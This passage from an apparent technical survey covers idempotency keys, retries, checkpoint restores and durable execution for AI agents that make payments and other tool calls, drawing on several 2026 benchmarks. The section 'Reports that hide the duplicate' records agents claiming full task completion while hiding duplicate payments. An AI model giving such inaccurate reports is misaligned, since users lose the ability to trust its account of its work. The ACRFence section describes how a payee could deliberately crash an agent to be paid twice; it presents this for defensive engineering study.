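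A third approach is to calculate the key from the arguments, so that nobody has to remember it. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools for agents, 40 of which can change data. For each of those 40, the developer lists the input fields that identify a request, and the system computes the key from them. If the same key arrives again within a set period, 24 hours by default, the system returns the first result without running the tool. Powertools, an AWS library for its cloud functions, similarly computes a key by hashing either the whole request or a chosen part of it.

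This stops the model's repeated calls even when the harness does not identify them as retries, but it also stops repetitions that the user wants. One of Pan and Hou's examples is a request to replace a broken coffee machine at a downtown branch. If the replacement breaks the same afternoon and the manager makes the same request, the system returns the first ticket. The agent will probably report creating a new one, because the reply looks like a success. Stripe marks such replies with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, which lets the harness detect them.

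Amazon's engineers faced this problem with virtual servers. Malcolm Featonby points out in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (quoted on Hypothesis) that a customer may want two identical machines. Amazon therefore prefers the caller to supply an identifier, which shows whether the customer wants one machine or two.

Kaithapuram's solution in Foojay is to build the key from the step, the tool, a hash of the arguments and an identifier for this run of the step. The harness assigns the run identifier when it plans the step and keeps it through every retry. This works if the harness can tell a retry from a new run. When the model repeats the transfer call after a timeout, a poorly designed harness may plan a new step, assign it a new identifier and make a second payment.

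| Source of the key | Retry after a lost reply | Second identical payment that the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| New random value for each attempt | Pays again | Pays |
| Hash of the arguments, kept for 24 hours | Returns the first receipt, but pays again after 24 hours | Returns the first receipt and doesn't pay |
| Hash of the arguments and a run identifier | Returns the first receipt if the harness keeps the same run identifier | Pays |
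| The user's confirmation event | Returns the first receipt while the server remembers the key | Pays |

The last row is the best choice for payments, because the user's decision distinguishes a new payment from a retry. CapLease's keys work this way, since they come from the authorisation record. Stripe's suggestion to use a shopping cart's identifier as the key is similar, if each purchase has its own cart.

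### What the Model Context Protocol offers

The current specification of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, leaves idempotency keys almost entirely to developers. The protocol does not enforce a tool's idempotent hint, and the hint does not supply a key. A payment tool that takes a key as an argument could truthfully carry the hint, since repeating the same arguments would repeat the key. But if the harness let the model write a new key for each call, a retry could still make a second payment.

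*wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a draft change to MCP, proposed a standard field for the key so that a client could retry after a timeout, but the proposal was closed without being adopted. Developers can still send a key among the tool's arguments, but each tool server then has its own name and rules for it. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

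Two features of the new specification make keys more important. A tool can now pause mid-call to ask for more information, and the client resumes it by sending the original call again with the answers. If the tool moved the money before it paused, resuming the call could move it again. The protocol also no longer keeps sessions, so any copy of a tool server can handle any request. The Model Context Protocol's developers present this as a way to avoid shared storage, but the copies still need shared storage for keys. If each copy of the bank's server kept keys only in its own memory, a copy that hadn't handled the original call would treat a retry as new.

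### Tools that accept no key

Many tools, such as ordinary email, have no field for an idempotency key. Each email normally has an identifier, but mail servers don't have to discard a second message with the same one, and a repeated tool call usually produces a message with a new identifier anyway.

Sometimes the action already has an identifier that can serve as the idempotency key. If the bank allows only one payment for each invoice number, a second attempt to pay invoice 1043 will fail. *Simple internal idempotency by ID* describes a team that used the identifiers of the objects it was creating because a full store of keys seemed too much work for a rare problem. The team ran both services, so it didn't have to defend against outsiders. This method doesn't work for an action that has no identifier of its own, such as a $50 gift, and it also blocks a legitimate second instalment on the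 same invoice.

Another option is a conditional write, like the compare-and-swap used for tokens. DynamoDB supports these, and a harness could use one to mark an invoice as paid only if it is unpaid. If the write succeeds but the reply is lost, a retry fails harmlessly because the invoice is already paid. But the failure doesn't show whether the harness's first request or somebody else's changed the invoice. And if an accountant has set the invoice back to unpaid in the meantime, the retry will succeed and mark it as paid again.

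For email, a company can put a gateway between its agents and the mail server. The gateway accepts a key with each call, stores the result and sends a message only when the key is new. This catches repeated calls from the model and the harness, as long as they all go through the gateway. It can't fully protect the last step, because the gateway may crash after the mail server accepts a message but before the gateway saves the result. Its records then don't show whether the message was sent, which is the same problem the harness had after the lost acknowledgement.

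### Why a key is not a permission

Any caller can make up a new key, so someone who steals the bank's credentials can send a thousand transfers with a thousand keys, and the server will carry out each of them exactly once. The server still needs z1, or some other proof that the user approved the transfer.

To combine the two without refusing honest retries, the server looks at the key before the token:

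1. Authenticate the caller.
2. Look up the key among that caller's own requests. If the transfer has finished and the arguments match, return the saved receipt. No money moves, so it doesn't matter that z1 has already been used.
3. If the key is new, check z1. Then mark z1 as used, save the key and move the money in one transaction.

A thief who sends z1 with a new key fails at step 3, while the harness that re-sends z1 with the old key gets its receipt. Searching only the caller's own requests also protects other customers. Jena and colleagues warn that an attacker could guess predictable keys and collect responses meant for someone else. They recommend long random keys, combined on the server with something that identifies the client.

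## What agents do when the outcome of a call is unknown

If the bank doesn't accept idempotency keys and its acknowledgement of the $500 transfer is lost, the model usually has to decide what to do next. It can check the account, wait, send the transfer again, ask a person or give up. Several studies in 2026 measured what agents do in this situation, including how often they repeat the action. Capable models rarely repeat a write when a quick check would reveal the first one, but they repeat it more than half the time when the first request is still on its way. Better reasoning can't fully solve this problem.

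### The LIMBO benchmark

The largest of these studies uses LIMBO, a simulated workplace that Li built to find out whether protection against duplicates belongs in the model, the harness or the tool. Its six services publish social media posts, charge customers, manage tickets, send email, store data and deploy software. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as charging three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance team, and one call goes wrong in one of twelve ways:

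| Fault | What the agent receives | What really happened | Safe recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Timeout | Nothing | Check, then send again |
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | The write took effect | Check, then move on |
| Late commit, fixed delay | Timeout | The write takes effect 90 seconds after sending | Send again with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Late commit, varying delay | Timeout | The write takes effect after 40 seconds to 2 hours | Send again with the same key |
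| Server error before the write | HTTP 500 | Nothing | Check, then send again |
| Server error after the write | HTTP 500 | The write took effect | Check, then move on |
| Interrupted batch | Timeout | Half the rows went in | Check, then send the missing rows |
| Double delivery | Success | The write took effect twice | Include a key in the first request |
| Brief unavailability, rate limit, long outage or renamed field (four faults) | A specific error | Nothing | Wait, stop or correct the call, depending on the error |

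The tools differ from one another as much as real ones do. Only the billing service and one social platform accept keys. Some services show a new record immediately, others take two or three minutes, and one platform has no way to list posts. An agent can also ask a simulated operator, who looks up the actual outcome and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

Li ran 25,930 trials with nine models. Most trials used a minimal harness, and some used a production harness (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or OpenAI's Codex CLI). A ledger hidden from the agent recorded every effect, including any that the agent later reversed, so a refund didn't erase a double charge from the record. A trial counted as an exactly-once success only if the agent finished the task and caused no effect more often than the task required.

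Many trials came in pairs with the same task and the same timeout message at the same simulated time, but the write had taken effect in only one of the two. Without this pairing, an agent could score perfectly by always retrying if every request was lost, or by never retrying if every request got through. Li checked that the agents couldn't tell the paired trials apart. Their first action after the timeout was the same in 87 per cent of pairs, compared with 82 per cent when Li ran one situation twice.

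Li took the idea of pairing from Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which applied it to 81 kinds of software task. By Li's account, the five models that Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. This is fairly close to the 39.8 per cent that Xu and colleagues found. Sun's study left out interrupted batches and services that are slow to show new records.

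### When checking works and when it fails

The next table shows how often agents caused a duplicate after each fault. It leaves out the ninth model, GPT-4.1, which completed only 87 per cent of its trials because of a usage limit.

| Fault | Six most capable models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error after the write | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit, fixed delay | 56% | 70% and 71% |
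| Double delivery | 74% | 75% each |

After a lost acknowledgement, the capable models nearly always looked for the record before acting, and found it. When the request had never run, agents finished the task in 99 per cent of trials, so they weren't simply avoiding retries.

The same habit causes the duplicates after a late commit. In one trial, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The call timed out, so it checked the recent posts, found no announcement and posted again. It reported that the task was complete, but the original request went through as well. In the same situation, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator, and only one post appeared. Of the six models, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate after late commits, at 25 per cent, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 72 per cent.

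Some agents waited before trying again, but all 123 that waited at least a minute before re-sending caused a duplicate. Almost all were using services that are slow to show new records, and they waited for the delay stated in the tool's description. That delay starts when a write takes effect, but the agents counted from the error. Suppose a post takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it and appears in the list 180 seconds later, or 270 seconds after sending. An agent that waits 180 seconds after the timeout checks too early.

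When a call is delivered twice, the agent receives an ordinary success and has no sign that anything went wrong. The duplicate rate is therefore almost the same for every model and depends on whether the tool accepts a key or is naturally safe to repeat.

Agents sometimes duplicated more writes when they could check whether the first had worked. After faults in which the write took effect, the capable models duplicated 28 per cent of non-idempotent writes on services that show new records immediately, and 31 per cent on slower ones. They duplicated only 13 per cent on the platform with no way to list posts, because they usually asked the operator instead of relying on a list that couldn't show a delayed request. The operator in Li's study always knew the answer, but a real support desk may not.

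Li also estimated how much each factor contributed to the differences in duplicate rates. For faults where a check could establish the call's outcome, the choice of model accounted for 53 per cent of the explained variation and the tool's rules for 30 per cent. For late commits and double delivery, the model accounted for 8 per cent and the tool's rules for 81 per cent. The harness had little effect in either case.

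### Why checking can't settle a delayed request

Li proved that careless checking doesn't cause the failures that follow late commits. Suppose the harness sends the $500 transfer without a key, and the call times out at time *t*.

1. In the first world, the network lost the request. Only a second request can pay the bill, so an agent that always gets the bill paid within time *T* must send one by *t + T*.
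2. In the second world, the request is delayed and the money moves at *t + δ*. The payment then takes up to a further time *λ* to appear in the account.
3. If *δ* is longer than *T + λ*, every check the agent makes before *t + T* gives the same answer in both worlds.
4. The agent therefore sends a second request in the second world too.
5. The delayed request then arrives, and the user has paid $1,000.

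An agent that waits an hour before re-sending a payment request will pay the bill twice if the original request arrives after two hours. Checking more often during that hour doesn't help, because every check shows the bill as unpaid whether the request was lost or only delayed. The agent can avoid a duplicate payment by never re-sending, but then the bill stays unpaid if the original request was lost.

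The argument fails if the bank guarantees that no request takes effect more than a time *Δ* after the timeout. The agent can then wait until *t + Δ + λ*, check once, and safely re-send if the payment isn't there. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

It would also help if agents could query the status of the request itself. In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues accept re-sending without a key only if the service confirms that the original request is over and can't take effect later, which a reply of "not found" doesn't do. To confirm this, the bank would have to track requests as well as payments.

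A key solves the problem without any waiting. If the original transfer and every retry carry the same key, and the bank acts on each key at most once, the user can't pay twice, whichever request arrives first. If the harness keeps resending until it gets an acknowledgement, the bill is also paid at least once. Li's proof covers every possible outcome, including an interrupted batch, provided the service resumes a batch where it stopped.

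The bank must also remember the key long enough to recognize a retry. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) describes a tool that looks for payment systems that could fail to do this, by comparing a key's lifetime with the longest delay the system could impose between two attempts.

### Keys on every tool

To test this, Li gave every non-idempotent write in LIMBO an optional key and changed nothing else. The duplicate rate across four models fell from 28 to 4 per cent. After late commits it fell from 61 to 9 per cent, and after double delivery from 74 to 7 per cent. The agents used the keys in 98 per cent of trials, although nobody told them to.

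Most of the remaining failures came from agents that started without a key. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late commit caused a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first request with no key, and 68 per cent of them caused duplicates. In two more, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both caused duplicates. Li suggests the harness should fix one key for each intended action and use it in place of any key the model writes on a retry. Sanjana Gopnal Swamy's IdempotencyBench (2026) had already found, using scripted agents, that keys prevent duplicates only if they stay the same across retries.

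*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result on a separate set of simulated business tasks. The software re-sent failed calls up to three times. With two small open models, this caused duplicates in 53 per cent of trials after a lost acknowledgement. Attaching keys lowered the figure only to 45 per cent, because just three of the twelve tools used them. In a later test with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, all twelve tools honoured keys. Among tasks that the agents could complete without a fault, recovery rose from 33 to 97 per cent, and the duplicates disappeared.

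UndoBench also shows that a key for each call isn't enough when a fault strikes halfway through an operation with several parts. In the four tasks where this happened, re-sending the call with its key never led to a successful recovery. Checking first recovered 26 per cent of trials, all from one cloud deployment task in which the agent could see which part was finished. Li's proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that the service can resume an interrupted batch, a feature that the developers of real tools would have to build.

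### Waiting as a substitute

If a tool doesn't accept a key, the harness can wait for an assumed maximum delay and then check the outcome before retrying. Li tested this with a fixed delay of 90 seconds and with heavy-tailed delays of 40 seconds to two hours, many of them short but a few very long.

| Policy | Exactly-once success, fixed delay | Exactly-once success, varying delay | Average simulated time per trial, varying delay |
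|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Assume 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Assume 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Assume 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Assume 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works very well if the true limit is short and known. When the delay was fixed, waiting on the assumption of a two-minute limit did slightly better than using keys, because agents didn't always use keys correctly. When the delay varied, 16 per cent of trials still had a duplicate with an hour's wait. Li chose this range of delays, so the results could be better or worse with a real service, but any finite wait will sometimes be too short if the delay has no upper limit.

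### Retrying and checking in software

Many software libraries retry failed requests automatically. When Li added this behaviour to the harness, exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 per cent. The library re-sent each write before reporting any error to the model, so even a model that would have checked before retrying had no opportunity to do so.

A wrapper, a layer of software around the tool, can instead check whether a call worked before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports tests of a wrapper that looks for the intended result after an unclear reply and re-sends the call, with a key, only if the result is missing. The tests used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. The first was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the second was to record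 an invoice. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72 to 20 per cent on the first task and from 76 to 20 per cent on the second.

These improvements are large, but the starting point was poor because the researchers told the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as the full wrapper, producing duplicates in about 20 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for the wrapper. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking. When Li rebuilt this kind of wrapper in LIMBO, it made little difference to capable models, which already checked before retrying, and it couldn't detect delayed requests any better than they could.

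A more elaborate safeguard made one model less careful. Li's guard attached keys where tools accepted them, checked before allowing a repeat, and blocked repeats that it couldn't check. The model was also told that the guard would verify the outcome before any identical retry. After late commits, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 12 per cent of trials without the guard but only 3 per cent with it. It relied on checking and retrying instead, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 per cent because the guard couldn't detect delayed requests either. The guard helped the weakest of the four models tested, raising its exactly-once success from 59 to 76 per cent. Li concludes that such software should attach keys silently, or state that the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

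Ordinary software can also choose the next step. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a planner that keeps a list of every state consistent with the replies so far. It rules out actions that could do new harm in any of those states, however unlikely. It then recommends checking, waiting, retrying, undoing a step or handing the task to a person.

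With this advice, two small models reached a provably safe completion in 30 of 58 cases, compared with 9 when they received only the evidence. The same safety check blocked harmful actions in both conditions, so the advice mainly helped the models finish. In a separate test without language models, three simpler methods completed as many cases as the planner, 28 of 37. All of these methods received a full list of the possible delays and outcomes in advance, which a bank is unlikely to supply. Zhu and colleagues treat "unresolved" as a legitimate result when the evidence is inconclusive.

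### Small changes in wording

Every task in LIMBO ended with a sentence asking the agent to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplicate rate rose from 12 to 22 per cent for faults where a check could show whether the call had taken effect. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29 to 51 per cent, while the rate for capable models rose from 4 to 7 per cent. After late commits, the rate across all models rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Users rarely add such a sentence when they ask an agent to pay a bill, so the main LIMBO results may slightly understate how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use.

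Tool descriptions also affect the duplicate rate. In the trials Li compared, removing the statements about how long new records take to appear raised the rate from 22 to 34 per cent. Adding a warning that writes were not idempotent didn't lower it.

RetryBench tests a single decision after a timeout. Liu and colleagues gave models four software tasks, such as creating an issue or publishing a release. In the first of two experiments, the prompt stated that the original key was valid and that no other key would prevent a duplicate. Some versions also displayed an extra, invalid key under different descriptions. The table shows what one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did in 40 attempts at each version:

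| Description of the invalid key | Reused the valid key | Used the invalid key | Left the task unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

Calling the invalid key a "recovery key" apparently made it look like the right choice, although the stated rules hadn't changed. Further phrasings gave a similar result. The model chose correctly 27 times out of 120 when the description contained "recovery key" and 113 times out of 120 when the description was neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the valid key every time. This is therefore a weakness of one model in a contrived situation, but real tool logs can contain keys from other operations. A harness that manages the key itself avoids the problem.

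Liu and colleagues also separate sound decisions from lucky ones in their scoring, by replaying each choice against every history consistent with the timeout. A retry with the wrong key works only if the original request failed, and otherwise creates a duplicate. A benchmark that tested only cases where the original request failed would count that retry as a success.

In the second experiment, where the models had no key and little information, the order of the options affected their choices. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list, and Liu and colleagues don't know why.

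### Reports that hide the duplicate

In LIMBO's main experiment, agents caused at least one duplicate in 1,279 trials. The agent reported completing the task in 90 per cent of those trials, and in 80 per cent it also listed nothing as uncertain. A user who read such a report would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

The agents that wrote these reports weren't necessarily careless. In a double delivery, the agent had received a normal success message, and in a late commit, the duplicate could appear after the agent had finished. But an agent that re-sends a payment after a timeout has enough information to warn the user that the first attempt might still go through. A harness could also add this warning, since it has a record of every call that timed out.

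Agents also showed no sign of taking more care with irreversible actions. They repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6 per cent of trials, compared with 6.3 per cent for actions they could undo, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Real services and longer tasks

All of these studies used simulated services and caused the faults deliberately. Their percentages describe what agents do after a fault. How often a bank's customers would pay twice also depends on how often real services lose replies or finish requests late, which none of the studies measured.

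Li has since tested real tools in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026). The six components included tools for files, code repositories, databases and web browsers, and five ran successfully. Writing the same content twice should be harmless, but a retry with the file tool can leave the file temporarily empty because the tool empties it before writing the new content. In one test, the original call paused just before emptying the file, and a retry wrote the file and reported success. The original call then resumed, emptied the file and wrote the content again. The final file was correct, but a program that read it between those two steps would have found it empty.

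With browser tools, a click can return successfully before the web page has saved anything, because the page may do the work later. If an agent pays a bill by clicking "Pay" on the bank's website, the tool's reply confirms only the click, not the payment. Li chose these cases to test particular mechanisms, so they don't show how common such problems are.

The simulated tasks were also fairly short. LIMBO's longest has about ten writes, and RetryBench has one decision. Task length can matter because caution at one step doesn't guarantee caution over a whole task. In a supporting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol made the cautious choice in all 128 attempts, leaving the task unresolved. But in LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it caused duplicates in 65 per cent of late-commit trials. The two tests also used different prompts and tasks.

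Small error rates also add up. If an agent duplicates 0.5 per cent of writes after lost acknowledgements, and each case is independent, it has about a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one duplicate over 100 such cases. Long tasks also give the agent's program more time to crash. Sah and colleagues' list of faults includes a crash after the program receives an acknowledgement but before it saves it. They didn't test this fault because their harness couldn't reproduce it realistically.

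## Crashes, checkpoints and restored state

When an agent's program crashes, the harness often restarts it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, so it doesn't have to start a long task over. Many harnesses also let users rewind an agent to an earlier state when it has gone wrong. Neither process reverses transactions the bank has already completed. If the $500 transfer went through after the checkpoint was saved, the restored agent has no record of it and may well make it again.

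### What a checkpoint leaves out

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what different systems save in a checkpoint. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the conversation, intermediate results and progress through the task. Coding agents such as Cline save the project's files. E2B, which provides isolated machines for agents to work in, saves the machine's whole disk and memory. None of these checkpoints includes the bank's records.

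More frequent checkpoints shorten the risky period but can't remove it, because acting and recording the action are still two steps. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows. They stopped each workflow between the two steps, resumed it with the framework's own recovery feature, and counted a failure if it repeated a completed action or skipped one that had never happened:

| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
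|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

If an agent crashes between paying a bill and recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts, while recording the payment first may leave the bill unpaid. The same problem arises when choosing whether to mark a token as used before or after a transfer. The researchers placed every fault at the worst possible point, so the table doesn't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

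Their broader survey gives a much lower figure. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems and restored each run from a randomly chosen checkpoint. In 40 of the 1,735 runs (2.3 per cent), the restored agent had no record of an outside effect that still remained. The rate is low mainly because most of the tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments, and few did anything lasting and unrepeatable through an outside service. An agent that pays bills all day would have this problem far more often.

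### Repeating the transfer with a new reference

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how a restored agent can get past a bank that checks for duplicates:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint just before the transfer.
2. The agent makes up a random reference and sends the transfer with it. The bank moves $500.
3. A later step, confirming the receipt with another service, goes wrong and crashes the agent.
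4. The harness restores the checkpoint, which contains neither the transfer nor its reference.
5. The agent makes up a new reference and sends the transfer again. The bank finds no match and moves another $500.

The bank's records then show two payments with different references, and neither looks wrong by itself. A payee who controls a service the agent relies on might cause the crash deliberately to be paid twice.

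The researchers tested this with Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model Qwen3-32B and using simulated services. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate action, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The restore therefore caused the duplicates, but the 100 per cent rate reflects a checkpoint that the researchers deliberately placed just before the action. They tested only one model.

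They also collected reports of repeated or stale tool effects from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks, and found some for every framework:

| Framework | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again when the agent resumes |
| OpenClaw | 6 | The same incoming message can trigger processing twice |
| CrewAI | 5 | The agent sends emails again |
| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after the user approves it |
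| Google ADK | 4 | Rewinding leaves outside services unchanged |
| Cursor | 4 | Undoing one agent's work reverts another's |
| AutoGen | 3 | The first step runs twice |
| OpenAI Agents | 3 | The agent repeats function calls |
| n8n | 3 | Retries charge a customer again |
| LiveKit | 2 | Tools run twice when the agent starts replying early |
| OpenHands | 1 | Agents repeat commits |
| Vercel AI | 1 | The agent repeats tool calls |

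Several of these reports concern ordinary retries, not checkpoints. The counts also depend on how many people use each framework and report problems. The more useful finding is that none of the 12 frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, checked five frameworks more systematically, with fixed programs in place of a model and a separate ledger to count effects. Four of the five handled interrupted work in different ways:

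| Framework | What happened to work already done |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | After a crash, it ran a completed task again, even though it had saved the result |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | It ran completed steps again, although its documentation promises otherwise |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | It repeated the part of a step before a pause, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | It couldn't resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step |

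LangGraph did not repeat completed tasks after an ordinary pause, such as waiting for a person's approval. A developer who tested only pauses could therefore miss the risk of repeated payments after a crash.

### Why the second request looks new

Khan's results show that a restored program can repeat an action without any model being involved. The usual protection is duplicate detection, which expects the caller to send the same key or the same arguments each time. A model makes this less reliable because it can change any part of the request, whereas an ordinary program varies in only a few places, such as the clock and the random number generator, and its programmers can save those values.

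Turning off deliberate randomness doesn't solve this. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that hosted models still vary at temperature zero, where they should always choose the most likely word. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Hosted services process several requests together, and the number of requests can affect that order. A tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. Some of the newest models have no temperature setting. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did repeat its output exactly, but few companies run agents this way.

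*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites tests of six models on 19 tasks, in which agents tended to use the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. This is a problem for payments because a restored agent is likely to call the transfer tool again, and the new call may have a different reference or a reworded note.

The simplest remedy is to create the idempotency key before the checkpoint. When the user approves the transfer, the harness saves the key and the complete request, takes the checkpoint, and only then contacts the bank. After a crash, the restored state contains both, so the harness can re-send the same request. In the ACRFence test, this would have let the bank recognise the second transfer as a repeat.

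The remedy fails if the user rewinds to a checkpoint from before the key existed. It is safer to calculate the key from the confirmation event and store it in the authorisation record, outside the agent's state, so the harness can find the same key whichever checkpoint it restores. The bank must still have a record of the key when the agent restarts.

### When a spent approval comes back

A checkpoint can also contain the permission. Suppose the harness saves the agent's state after the agent receives z1 but before it uses z1. If someone restores that checkpoint after the transfer, the agent has z1 again and no record of having used it.

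A reused token is harmless if the tool server keeps a record of used tokens. Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested servers with and without such a record. The server without one accepted a reused token in 2 of 2 attempts, while the server with one refused every reused token. Two attempts is a small sample, but the server's check is deterministic.

In their example, a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and after a rewind the same approval is used to delete another customer's data. A digest of the arguments, like the one in z1, would prevent the approval from being reused for a different customer, but it would not prevent a second transfer to the same payee.

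The record of used tokens must also be stored outside whatever the harness restores. If the harness writes "z1 used" in the agent's memory, a rewind erases it. A file on the agent's machine would survive a rewind of the conversation but not a restore of the whole machine. More complete checkpoints keep the agent's own state more consistent, but they are also more likely to erase a record stored with the agent.

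Khan found a related weakness in how LangGraph handles approvals. LangGraph can pause before a payment, save a checkpoint and wait for the user's answer. When several processes resumed the same paused task at once, each of them could carry out the action. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process did so, and in the other four at least 93 per cent did. This is the same race as the one between workers A and B, with an approval in place of a token. When Khan made each process claim the approval in a shared store before running anything, only one process went ahead.

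Changing an answer didn't work either. When Khan's test program answered "yes" to an approval request, returned to the same checkpoint and answered "no", LangGraph saved the second answer but acted on the first. The cause was a rule that once a checkpoint has an answer, later requests get the same result. This rule makes it safe to send the same answer twice.

Khan proved that no system can handle repeated answers and deliberate new attempts correctly if the requests look the same:

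1. The user answers "yes", and the agent pays $500.
2. A second, identical "yes" arrives for the same checkpoint.
3. In one history, the network delivered the first answer twice, so the system should do nothing.
4. In another, the user rewound the agent and wants a second payment, so the system should pay.
5. The system receives the same data in both histories, so whatever it does is wrong in one of them.

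Choosing at random doesn't help, because the system would still be wrong at least half the time in one of the two histories. The request therefore needs a marker, such as a new confirmation event, that distinguishes a new attempt from a retry.

### Durable execution

A durable execution engine is software that records a program's progress so that another machine can continue after a crash. Temporal is one example. Its developers divide a program into a workflow, which decides the order of the steps, and activities, which do the work. Temporal's documentation lists both card payments and calls to language models as suitable activities. Programs called workers run the code, while Temporal's server keeps a list of events for each workflow. The $500 transfer could run like this:

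1. A worker calls the model as one activity, and Temporal records its output, a request for the transfer.
2. The worker calls the bank as a second activity, and Temporal records the receipt.
3. The worker crashes.
4. Another worker runs the workflow code from the beginning, but takes the results of both activities from the event history. It contacts neither the model nor the bank.

The model can't reword the transfer because it doesn't generate the request again. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends this approach for agents in general, with a log of every model output and tool response.

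An action can be repeated if a crash happens after an outside call but before its result is recorded. Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains that the event history does not record an activity's result until the activity returns or fails. If the bank moves the money and the worker crashes before reporting back, the history has no record of the payment and Temporal retries the activity. Temporal guarantees that a retried activity "will be observed as completed exactly once", though it may run several times. That guarantee applies to Temporal's own records, so the bank could still make two payments.

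Temporal also can't directly detect that a worker has crashed. It waits for a time limit and then assumes the activity has stopped. If the worker is only slow, the first transfer may still be in progress when the second begins.

*Idempotent distributed transactions*, one of Temporal's design guides, states that "no activity runs more than once to completion". The crash just described, which comes from Temporal's own reference pages, is a counterexample. Both documents recommend making activities safe to repeat, normally by sending the bank an idempotency key.

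They differ on how to create the key. The reference page combines the identifier of the current run with the identifier of the activity. This key stays the same when Temporal retries the activity, but if someone starts the task again as a new run, the key changes and the bank will pay again. The design guide combines the workflow's identifier, which the developer can choose, with a fixed name for the step. For the $500 transfer, the developer could use the confirmation event as the workflow's identifier. A second run for the same approval would then produce the same key, though Temporal would normally refuse to start the duplicate workflow.

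Smaller activities also limit what Temporal repeats after a failure. If one activity both makes the transfer and confirms the receipt, a failed confirmation causes Temporal to repeat the transfer. With two separate activities, Temporal repeats only the confirmation. Smaller activities make the event history longer, which seems a minor drawback when money is involved.

Two studies tested such logs with agents. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a platform for running agents on cloud and local machines, tested tasks whose worker failed partway through. A log of completed operations reduced duplicate writes from six per task to none and added about 0.9 seconds to a task that ran normally. If a crash came after an action had taken effect on an outside service but before it was logged, the log alone couldn't prevent a duplicate. The service also had to recognise repeated requests.

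Song Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, combined a ledger, keys at the tool and a reconciliation step, which establishes after a crash what had happened. In 200 crashes followed by a replay, the full system repeated no effects, while each of two simpler versions repeated 117. Without reconciliation, the system still repeated no effects, but in all 100 cases where the program crashed after the effect, it couldn't tell whether the action had succeeded. Xu ran all the tests on single machines with deliberately introduced faults.

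### Replaying an action or starting a new branch

A durable execution engine works well after a crash, when the program should carry on as before. But a user who rewinds an agent usually wants it to do something different, and replaying the log would repeat the mistake.

ACRFence is a proposal for handling both cases. A program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call, with its arguments and the branch of the task that made it. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that change from run to run, such as references and times, and look for differences in what the agent is trying to do, such as the amount or the recipient. There are three outcomes:

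- If the call matches an earlier one, the agent gets the saved response and nothing runs again. This is a replay.
- If the call differs, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier action. The agent must explicitly start a new branch, or fork, before it can continue.
- If the call uses a spent permission, ACRFence tells the agent before the call goes out.

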